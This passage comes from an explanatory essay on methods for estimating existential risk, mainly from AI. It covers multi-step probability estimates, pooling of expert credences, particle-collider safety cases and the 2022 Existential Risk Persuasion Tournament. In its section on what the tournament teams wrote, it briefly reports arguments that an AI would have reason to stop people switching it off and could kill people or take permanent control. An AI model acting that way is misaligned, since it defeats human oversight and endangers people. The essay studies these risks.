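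Soares wanted to reverse Carlsmith's argument, so that survival requires many things to go right. The direction matters a great deal when people favour middling probabilities. With six things at 50% each, the risk is 1.6% if catastrophe requires all six to go wrong, but 98.4% if survival requires all six to go right. Someone equally willing to accept both kinds of list hasn't learned much about the risk from either.

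### Multiplied and direct estimates compared

If splitting a risk into steps pushes estimates down, people should tend to get a lower probability by multiplying their estimates for each step than by estimating the whole risk directly. Two comparisons from the reviews of Carlsmith's report fit this pattern.

| | Product of the premises | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' medians | 0.2% | 1% |
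| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |

The gap between Kokotajlo's overall estimate and the product of his premises is less dramatic than it looks. His probabilities for the six premises average about 87%, and an average of 93% would have made the product 65%. He had also raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern, so he may have deliberately put his overall estimate above the product. Eight other reviewers gave a number for every premise, and each one's overall estimate is within one percentage point of the product. Most of them probably just multiplied, in which case their answers don't test the method.

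Using medians could explain some of the superforecasters' gap. Suppose three people estimate two steps. One says 20% and 90%, another says 90% and 20%, and the last says 30% for both. Multiplying each person's estimates gives 18%, 18% and 9%, so the median product is 18%. But the median for each step is 30%, and multiplying those medians gives only 9%, even though no one made an error.

The same panel answered a version with only two steps. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The product is 2.4%, twelve times the product of their six medians. Some of the difference must come from the later date and the different definition, but it is consistent with the idea that more steps lead to lower estimates.

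None of this shows whether the direct or the multiplied estimate is more accurate. A direct estimate may be higher because it includes routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, or because a vivid story made the whole sequence seem more probable than it is. To test whether splitting an estimate into premises improves accuracy, researchers need questions whose answers can be checked.

### Language models told to split a question

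In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) put questions of this kind to language models. They gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions that would resolve in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The topics included elections, wars, share prices and the weather. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 other prompts that each added a different piece of advice.

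The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The four models had average Brier scores between 0.208 and 0.227.

| Advice in the prompt | Change in Brier score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how often the event would happen in similar cases | −0.014 | No |
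| Start from a base rate | −0.011 | No |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 | No |
| Start from a prior and update it | +0.030 | Yes |

Asking the models to break an event into parts made no clear difference, and asking for Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts worse. Forecasts from the Bayesian prompt were an average of 19.9 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain request, so the prompt may have made the models more confident but no better informed. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning.

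A second study also included two models trained to reason at length before answering. One of the new prompts, which experienced human forecasters had written, told the models to think of two or three related statements and give new odds assuming each was true. This prompt raised the Brier score by 0.023, again making the forecasts significantly worse.

These results come from 2024 models responding to a single prompt, and they don't show that people forecast worse when they use Bayes' rule or split a question. Many of the questions, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than a week earlier, also had no natural stages. The study does show that following a method's outward steps is not enough to make a forecast more accurate.

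### Five ways to survive

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recently disputed a five-stage estimate of AI risk by Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger. The blogger had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and disagreed with their near-certainty of disaster. He listed five ways humanity might avoid extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed.

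| Way to avoid catastrophe | Chance that it works | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see dangerous behaviour and shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said he had explicitly conditioned on the failure of the other stages, and that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He also said his estimate differed from Silver's because Trump would very likely get through the remaining stages if he had got through three, whereas a failure to make AI safe by ordinary training wouldn't guarantee that everything else fails. He did not find 2.6% reassuring, and he thinks the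 world should do much more to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Harms replies that calling a number conditional doesn't make it conditional. The third stage applies only if ordinary training has failed, yet Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism at that stage include shaping the AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments. The second stage already largely covers those methods. Similarly, the hope that frightening behaviour will lead to a worldwide ban appears in both the first and fourth stages.

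This is Harms's best objection, and a small correction for it has a large effect. Suppose that learning of the failure of ordinary training lowers the chance that other methods work from 70% to 40%, and that both failures lower the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 40%. These figures are invented. The risk then becomes

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 7.8%,

three times the original estimate.

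Harms is less convincing when he attacks the fourth stage. He says a successful shutdown needs five things to happen: the AI must be scary, and people must notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quotes Bentham's Bulldog's own remark that five steps at 80% each have only about a one-in-three chance of all happening. But this uses the method he is criticising. If governments had united against an AI system and beaten it, a lasting ban would be much easier to imagine, so the later steps may deserve more than 80%.

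He also says the list leaves out other routes, such as people using AI to build weapons, a single rogue system among many safe ones, or a gradual loss of human control. Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse a separate, larger probability of 8%, so the 2.6% from the five stages was never his estimate of all existential risk from AI.

Harms shows how splitting can exaggerate a danger by considering each of the next hundred years separately. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might find it reasonable to estimate a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI that year, given survival until then. Using the same estimate for every year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within the century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

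Harms proposes reducing the five stages to two: whether anyone builds superintelligent AI, and whether things go well if they do. Regrouping alone does not change the answer, because the original numbers imply a 2.9% risk if someone builds it, and 0.9 × 2.9% is still 2.6%. The answer changes only if Bentham's Bulldog would give a higher risk when asked directly about the whole second stage. Harms thinks that anyone who puts this risk below 5% is overconfident or uninformed.

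### When to split an estimate

Two stages would also hide the question of whether today's AI models are already aligned, which Harms says is the two writers' central dispute. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they are and may stay that way with ordinary training, while Harms thinks they only look friendly because they are too weak to do serious harm. Someone trying to settle the dispute would want a separate stage for that question.

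Splitting an estimate into steps works best for producing a final number when each step has its own evidence, as when a business knows how many customers it loses at each stage. It works badly when every probability comes from the same general impression of the future, because the estimator may count that impression several times.

If one unknown fact affects most of the steps, it should be the first branch of the calculation. In the three safeguards example, a person who first asks whether the problem is hard can multiply within each branch and get 36.5% without imagining any surprises. Silver could have started with the chance that party leaders were able to stop Trump. If he had put that at 85%, and Trump's chances at 1% if they were able to and 70% if not, the total would have been about 11%, which is within the range he later thought reasonable. These figures are invented, and Silver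 might not have thought of this branch in 2015, since he would first have had to doubt the theory behind his forecast.

Estimating the risk in more than one way also helps. A person can make one estimate from a list of what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, another from a list of what must go right for humanity to survive, and compare both with a direct estimate. If they get 3%, 60% and 10%, at least two of the numbers are wrong. They can then look for a step that they judged differently in the two lists, since averaging the numbers wouldn't show which are wrong.

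## Uncertain inputs, flawed models and the averaging of opinions

Carlsmith's estimate ran from about 0.1% to about 40%, depending on whether he used low or high numbers for his six premises. If errors in the premises are unrelated, both extremes are unlikely, because all six numbers would have to be wrong in the same direction. A simulation is more realistic because it lets some inputs be high while others are low.

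### Drawing the inputs at random

The estimator replaces each input with a distribution, which gives the values the input might take and how likely each one is. A computer then draws one value at random from each distribution, multiplies the values and records the product. After thousands of repetitions, the recorded products show how much the answer could vary.

Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and the probability of each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Each step averages 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. The simulation would draw from eight equally likely combinations of these probabilities.

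| Steps at 90% | Number of combinations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean of the eight products is also 12.5%. But seven of the eight are below it, and the median is only 4.5%, halfway between 0.9% and 8.1%.

The two means agree whenever the inputs are independent. If one step is equally likely to be a or b, and another is equally likely to be c or d, the mean product is

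(ac + ad + bc + bd)/4 = (a + b)/2 × (c + d)/2,

which is the product of the two means. The same factoring works with more values, more steps and unequal weights. A simulation therefore shows the spread and the median, but it leaves the mean where it was.

The mean does change when the inputs are related to each other, which is why a hidden common cause raised the answer from 12.5% to 36.5% in the earlier example of three safeguards.

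### The 1.6% estimate of AI risk

A writer with a background in health economics ran a simulation of this kind for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 entry in an essay contest held by the grant-maker Future Fund. The inputs came from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey adapted Carlsmith's premises, assuming that AGI is invented and adding a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately give it a catastrophic task.

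The average answers to the six questions multiplied to 18.7%. When respondents estimated the whole risk directly, the average was 23.2%. The writer then ran 5,000 simulations, each picking one respondent's answer at random for each question and multiplying the six answers. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

The essay's main figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root (where n is the number of probabilities) and converts the result back to a probability. The writer concluded that the risk is probably below 3%, and that people who study AI risk have systematically overestimated it.

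The method comes from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no signs of alien civilisations. If a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain 10 billion civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion. That average is misleading when the question is whether any exist, because there is an even chance that none do.

When the probability of an event is uncertain, the mean of its possible values, weighted by how likely each is, is the probability of the event. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. Out of 1,000 such cases, we would expect 0.5 catastrophes among the 500 at 0.1% and 100 among the 500 at 20%. The chance of catastrophe is therefore about 10%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 1.6%.

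Decisions based on expected value depend on the 10% figure. A 10% chance that all eight billion people alive would die amounts to about 800 million expected deaths. A 1.6% chance would give about 125 million, and a government relying on that number would spend far too little.

The essay's simulations had an ordinary mean of about 9.6%. In a later discussion, the writer took the ordinary mean of the answers to each of the six questions and multiplied the means, which gave 9.7%. So the estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 18.7% to 1.6% because of the choice of average, not because of uncertainty about the inputs.

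The 18.7% figure comes from taking the geometric mean of the odds for each question, which gives great weight to answers close to 100%. For example, the ordinary mean of 60% and 99.9% is 80%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 97%. The 1.6% figure comes from applying the same method to the final products, many of which were close to zero and pulled the result down.

The writer's better argument is that the spread matters for planning, because if researchers could find out whether the risk is high or low, governments could prepare for the right case. Suppose a safety programme is worth its cost only if the risk is above 5%. A government that knows only the 10% average should pay for it. If a cheap study could first show whether the true figure was 0.1% or 20%, the government could avoid the expense half the time.

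Respondents gave only single numbers, though, so the survey can't show how much of their uncertainty research could resolve. A respondent who answers 50% may think the outcome is a matter of luck, or may be unsure whether the problem is very easy or very hard. More research would help much more in the second case.

Mixing different people's answers causes a further problem, and the writer admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Suppose one respondent gives 90% for all six steps and another gives 10% for all six. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 53% and one in a million, which average 26.6%. Drawing each step's answer at random from either person gives a mean product of only 0.5⁶ = 1.6%.

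The effect was smaller in the real survey. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gave a mean of 17.3%, compared with 9.6% when the simulation mixed answers from different respondents. The higher figure is the better summary if the answers are correlated because the steps are connected, rather than because some respondents are more pessimistic than others.

### Combining three people's credences

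The choice of average matters just as much when there are only a few numbers. Suppose three researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 0.1%, 1% and 50%. Pooling these credences, or combining them into one, by arithmetic mean gives 51.1/3, or 17%. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 1. Their product is 1 to 98,901, and its cube root is about 1 to 46, or 2.1%. Surveys often report the median, which here is 1%.

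| Credences | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17.0% | 2.1% |
| One in a billion, 1%, 50% | 17.0% | 0.02% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 99.9% | 33.7% | 17.8% |

The researcher's 50% estimate keeps the arithmetic mean above 16.6%, however low the other estimates are. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to low numbers, and a single credence of zero makes it zero. Leaving out outlying answers in the AI essay raised the 1.6% to about 7%.

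*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on LessWrong, defends the arithmetic mean. (Averaging log odds, the logarithms of the odds, is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds.) Suppose exactly one of the three researchers has a sound view of the subject, and we have no idea which. Then 0.1%, 1% and 50% each have a one-in-three chance of being the right figure, and the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean.

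The post also shows that taking the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Three experts consider three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean gives every event 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. A commenter suggested scaling the results up so that they total 100%. The post's writer replied that the first event's probability would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

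One argument for the geometric mean is that people who give extreme estimates may have good reasons for them. Somebody who puts a risk at one in a billion is claiming to know much more than somebody who puts it at one in a thousand, but replacing one estimate with the other barely changes a group's arithmetic mean.

The geometric mean also fits well with Bayesian updating, because the result doesn't depend on whether the researchers update before or after pooling their estimates. Suppose all three see a piece of evidence and agree that it is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The geometric mean gives 17.8% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 33.7% if they update first and 67.2% if they pool first.

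A defender of the arithmetic mean can answer that pooling first is correct if only one researcher is right. In that case, the evidence also makes it more likely that the researcher at 50% is right, so that researcher's estimate should get more than a third of the weight afterwards.

Commenters on the post say the geometric mean beats the arithmetic mean on real forecasting questions. One of them also simulated experts who each saw the same stream of evidence up to a different moment. The geometric mean again did better, because the experts with more extreme forecasts had usually seen more of it. This is useful evidence about ordinary questions, but it doesn't show which rule works better for a risk where the experts disagree about how the world works.

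The numbers alone are not enough to decide which average to use. In one example from the same discussion, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and one puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million.

Now suppose ten people estimate the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine guess 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds that every known variant of the COVID-19 virus contains it, and estimates 1 in 10. The ten numbers are the same as before, but this time we should believe the outlier.

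Sometimes neither average is right. If two people start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that lowers their credence to 25%, each has evidence of 3 to 1 against. Their combined evidence is 9 to 1 against, which lowers the credence to 10%, but both averages give 25%. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no single rule suits every occasion. They also discuss keeping a range of probabilities instead of choosing one number.

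For decisions about existential risk, the case for the arithmetic mean is usually stronger. People who put the risk at 0.1% and 50% tend to hold rival views of how the world works, which is close to only one of them being right. But the weights need not be equal. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the researcher who says 50% is the one to trust, and splits the rest evenly between the other two, gets 5.5% instead of the 17% that equal weights give.

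### When the calculation may be wrong

A single calculation needs an average of this kind too, because there is some chance that the calculation is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

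P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The second term is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the cause would almost certainly be something the report had got wrong.

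One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. One study estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though mostly from rounding and copying.

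Ord and colleagues distinguish between mistakes in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but he worked before anyone knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.

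### The safety case for particle colliders

Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, some people worried that it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of strange matter that could convert the Earth into strange matter too. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, many at much higher energies. A 1999 analysis used this fact to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

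The analysis took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that the argument ignored a selection effect, since only people on surviving planets can look back at a safe record. Thomas's reply to the anthropic shadow suggests that this correction may have been unnecessary. Even if it was needed, the error did not mean that the collider was dangerous, because Tegmark and Bostrom's own limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion per year.

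The main fear about the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was that it might create a black hole. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous ones fail. First, several theories imply that tiny black holes would decay at once. Second, if they didn't decay, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly to be dangerous when made in a collider but harmless when made by cosmic rays, and current physics suggests they couldn't. Third, if they did lose it, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

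Layers like these can reduce the chance of a complete failure a great deal. If each argument has a 1% chance of failing even after the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if the first failure would show that physicists had badly misunderstood gravity, the others become less reliable. With a 20% chance of failure for each of them, the result is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1 in 2,500. (These figures are invented.)

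Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk in Oxford. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the safety argument is wrong, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it is. Together these give a risk of one in a trillion, which is 10²⁸ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰, so Mangano's figure makes no practical difference to the total.

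### Whether the second term is only a guess

One objection is that nobody knows the probability of a disaster if the safety argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it is for the LHC. The table shows how much the result depends on this probability, assuming a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a world population of 6.5 billion, as in their paper.

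| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 0.15% | 1 in 6.7 million | about 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.65 |

Ord and colleagues use 1,000 expected deaths as an example limit. The LHC would stay within it only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume this without further argument, but they have no argument that the chance is higher, so the formula does not show that the LHC was too dangerous to run.

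The objection still does not justify the one-in-a-billion figure. Leaving out the second term is also a guess, and a very optimistic one, because it treats the risk as zero if the argument fails. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, adds that risk management often has to use imprecise and contested expert judgements. When a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options, and evaluating it also requires a probability.

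The guess can also be better or worse informed. If an argument turns out to be worthless, a person should return to roughly what they would have believed without it. Ord and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to explain why nobody needs to worry that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. There is no plausible way for it to do so, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster.

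Physicists had at least described ways a collider could cause a disaster, but these required several unconfirmed things to be true together. A dangerous strangelet, for instance, would have to be more stable than ordinary matter, negatively charged and likely enough to interact with ordinary matter. Someone could estimate the probability of each condition, but the result would have the usual problems of a multi-step estimate.

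The Earth's survival since the LHC started up is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because survival was almost certain whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

Ord and colleagues also apply the objection to themselves. If there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is mistaken and people should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the combined estimate is 0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million. That is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's estimate.

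They recommend asking other people to repeat the calculations, looking for independent arguments, and having one team try to demonstrate a danger while another assesses the risk. These measures make a flaw in the risk estimate less likely. An independent argument may also lower the estimated probability of disaster in the case where the first argument is wrong.

Doubt about the argument behind a one-in-a-billion estimate pushes the estimate up, because almost any other number is higher. Doubt can push a moderate estimate either way. Carlsmith's original estimate was 5%. If there is a 30% chance that his way of dividing up the problem is badly wrong, the total falls to 3.8% if the risk in that case is 1%, but rises to 9.5% if it is 20%. Very high estimates usually fall. If an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe but has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would then be 20%, the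 overall estimate should be about 91%.

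## Asking experts and forecasters for a number

In the last example, the 20% risk if the argument is wrong would have to come from somebody's judgement rather than a calculation. Most well-known estimates of existential risk are judgements too, whether a person gives one number for the final outcome or, like Carlsmith, one for each step.

There are other methods. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) compared ten of them in *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* and found no single best one. They complained that people who study existential risk often repeat figures from poor uses of a method when better ones exist. In a reply the same year, Seth Baum argued that the easiest methods to use tend to give the worst results, and that some decisions about a risk don't require its probability.

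Asking people for a number is very easy, but *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews more structured techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the Delphi technique, experts give forecasts anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. In cross-impact analysis, experts also estimate how each event would change the chances of the others, which addresses the problem of hidden connections between steps. Koessler and Schuett doubt that simple diagrams of causes and failures can reveal much about catastrophic AI risk on their own, because technical, economic and political factors affect one another. All these techniques still rely on experts' opinions, but they make it easier to see where the experts disagree.

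### Toby Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He puts the risk from AI that doesn't share human values at one in ten, which is more than half of the total. He presents the figures as his own judgements after years of studying the subject, and warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI gives a range of about 3% to 30%.

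In an interview about the book, Ord explained his one-in-ten estimate. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that humanity would survive the change and stay in charge of its future. That gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. His estimates already allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. In a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen.

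Before Ord's book, people often quoted an informal survey that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom carried out at a conference on catastrophic risks in Oxford in 2008. The median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 19%. The median was 5% for superintelligent AI killing at least a billion people and 5% for it killing everyone. Taken literally, these two medians would mean that any AI disaster bad enough to kill a billion people would leave no survivors. It seems more likely that respondents chose round numbers without comparing their answers to the two questions.

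### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a much more careful attempt. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose basing policy on such numbers, consider it the best exercise of its kind. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate change or existential risk in general.

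The organisers, led by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, looked for some participants on the Effective Altruism Forum. A notice there, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people to register by first answering questions about their views on existential risk. Two analysts independently reviewed applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and a third person settled their disagreements.

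Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved on to mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and each team wrote a summary of its members' reasons.

Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so for dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for good written arguments.

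The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and an article on the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute. In the AI rows, “experts” means the AI experts.

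| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' 3% is the median of only 29 widely varying answers. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, so at least a quarter were less worried than the median superforecaster. Another quarter gave 12% or more. Saying that AI experts "think" the risk is 3% is misleading, because many of them would strongly reject that number.

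The size of the gap between the groups also depends on the date.

| Extinction caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| By 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| By 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts also estimated the chance of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts' was 6% and 7%. The experts' median was thus six times the superforecasters' for 2100, but only a little over twice as high for 2200. This fits the later eight-week study of sceptics and concerned experts, in which much of the disagreement was about timing.

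Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI. The estimate had been 0.225% among those who answered the later survey. But the later question, as the article quotes it, asked about human extinction without naming a cause. The superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, so some of the increase may have come from the change of question.

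### Ord and the superforecasters compared

Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pathogens are far above the superforecasters', but their estimates for nuclear war are close.

| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.0043% |
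| All causes | 17% | 1% |

Ord's estimates cover a broader outcome, which includes a permanent collapse with many survivors, and a period about 20 years longer. Both differences should make his numbers higher, so the superforecasters may have been more worried about nuclear war than he was, even though their figure is slightly lower. The tournament's nuclear experts were even more worried, with a median of 0.55% for extinction.

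Hadshar says that Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree on the relative sizes of the risks, if not on their absolute sizes. They do roughly agree on how nuclear war compares with natural hazards, with Ord estimating that it is 10 times as risky and the superforecasters 17 times. But they disagree about AI, which Ord estimates is 100 times as risky as nuclear war and the superforecasters estimate is only five times as risky.

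The pathogen estimates deserve less weight than the others because nobody had debated those questions or written up the arguments. The tournament's funders feared that discussing engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information, so the organisers left the topic out of the main event and asked about it once in a survey afterwards.

The superforecasters' estimates for individual causes of extinction also add up to about 0.5%, half of their 1% estimate for all causes. They may have had other causes in mind, and medians for separate risks don't have to add up to the median for the total. But the forecasters may also have paid little attention to the difference between 0.5% and 1%.

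### What the teams wrote

Many arguments for a low risk of extinction were about how hard it would be to kill everyone. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that there are about 10,000 uncontacted people, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. Another thought a hostile AI would have no more reason to hunt down villagers in remote parts of Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Teams also expected people to fight back, and some thought an AI might look in space for the resources it needed.

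On the other side, teams suggested that AI could kill people with engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or technologies that nobody has thought of yet. It might also do so as a side effect, for instance by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Others argued that an AI would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and that a single careless developer could create such a system.

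The arguments about remote villages are good reasons to doubt that AI would reduce the population to below 5,000, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it would cause an existential catastrophe. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and ignored a few million people in deserts and forests, Ord and Carlsmith would count that as an existential catastrophe, but it would not meet the tournament's definition of extinction. Someone could therefore accept all of the raccoon team's reasoning and still agree with Ord's 10%.

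Some of the other arguments look weaker now. Several teams doubted that larger versions of existing AI models would lead to AGI, and noted that earlier predictions of AGI had failed. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A team that argued the opposite cited GPT-3, which had learned simple arithmetic without anyone programming it to.

Narayanan and Kapoor read the written arguments and found no quantitative models behind the forecasts, especially for what would happen once powerful AI existed. They conclude that the participants were speculating much as anyone else might. This fairly describes how the participants reached their numbers, but some arguments can still be better than others, and a reader can check whether they apply to the event in question, as with the remote villages.

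### Why so few people changed their minds

The tournament paid people to persuade one another, but the two groups ended about as far apart as they began. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing the evidence, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. That is easier to get away with when nobody will check the forecasts for decades.

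They offer two findings in support. People who were very concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. Both findings fit the explanation, but the first could also reflect a consistent view, because someone who expects dangerous AI in 2045 should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

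The format probably made it harder for participants to persuade each other. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled waiting over a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. They had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, and never got to know their teammates, most of whom were anonymous usernames. Another said they had never changed their mind through written comments, though they often had in conversation. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

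People with very different priors can update correctly and still disagree, so a failure to agree is weaker evidence of bias than it might seem. It also isn't obvious which group should have moved, since the groups later did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

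The groups disagreed much less about priorities than about probabilities. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%). In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the largest share when dividing $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending money on these risks. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI risk was underfunded at the time, not that it deserved the most money overall.

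### Percentages and "one in X"

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates who were not in the tournament. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' 6%. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample answered in a different format. They saw ten example probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in a lifetime and 1 in 10 million for a newborn baby becoming a US president. They then filled in the X in "1 in X".

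| Median answer | As a percentage | As "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

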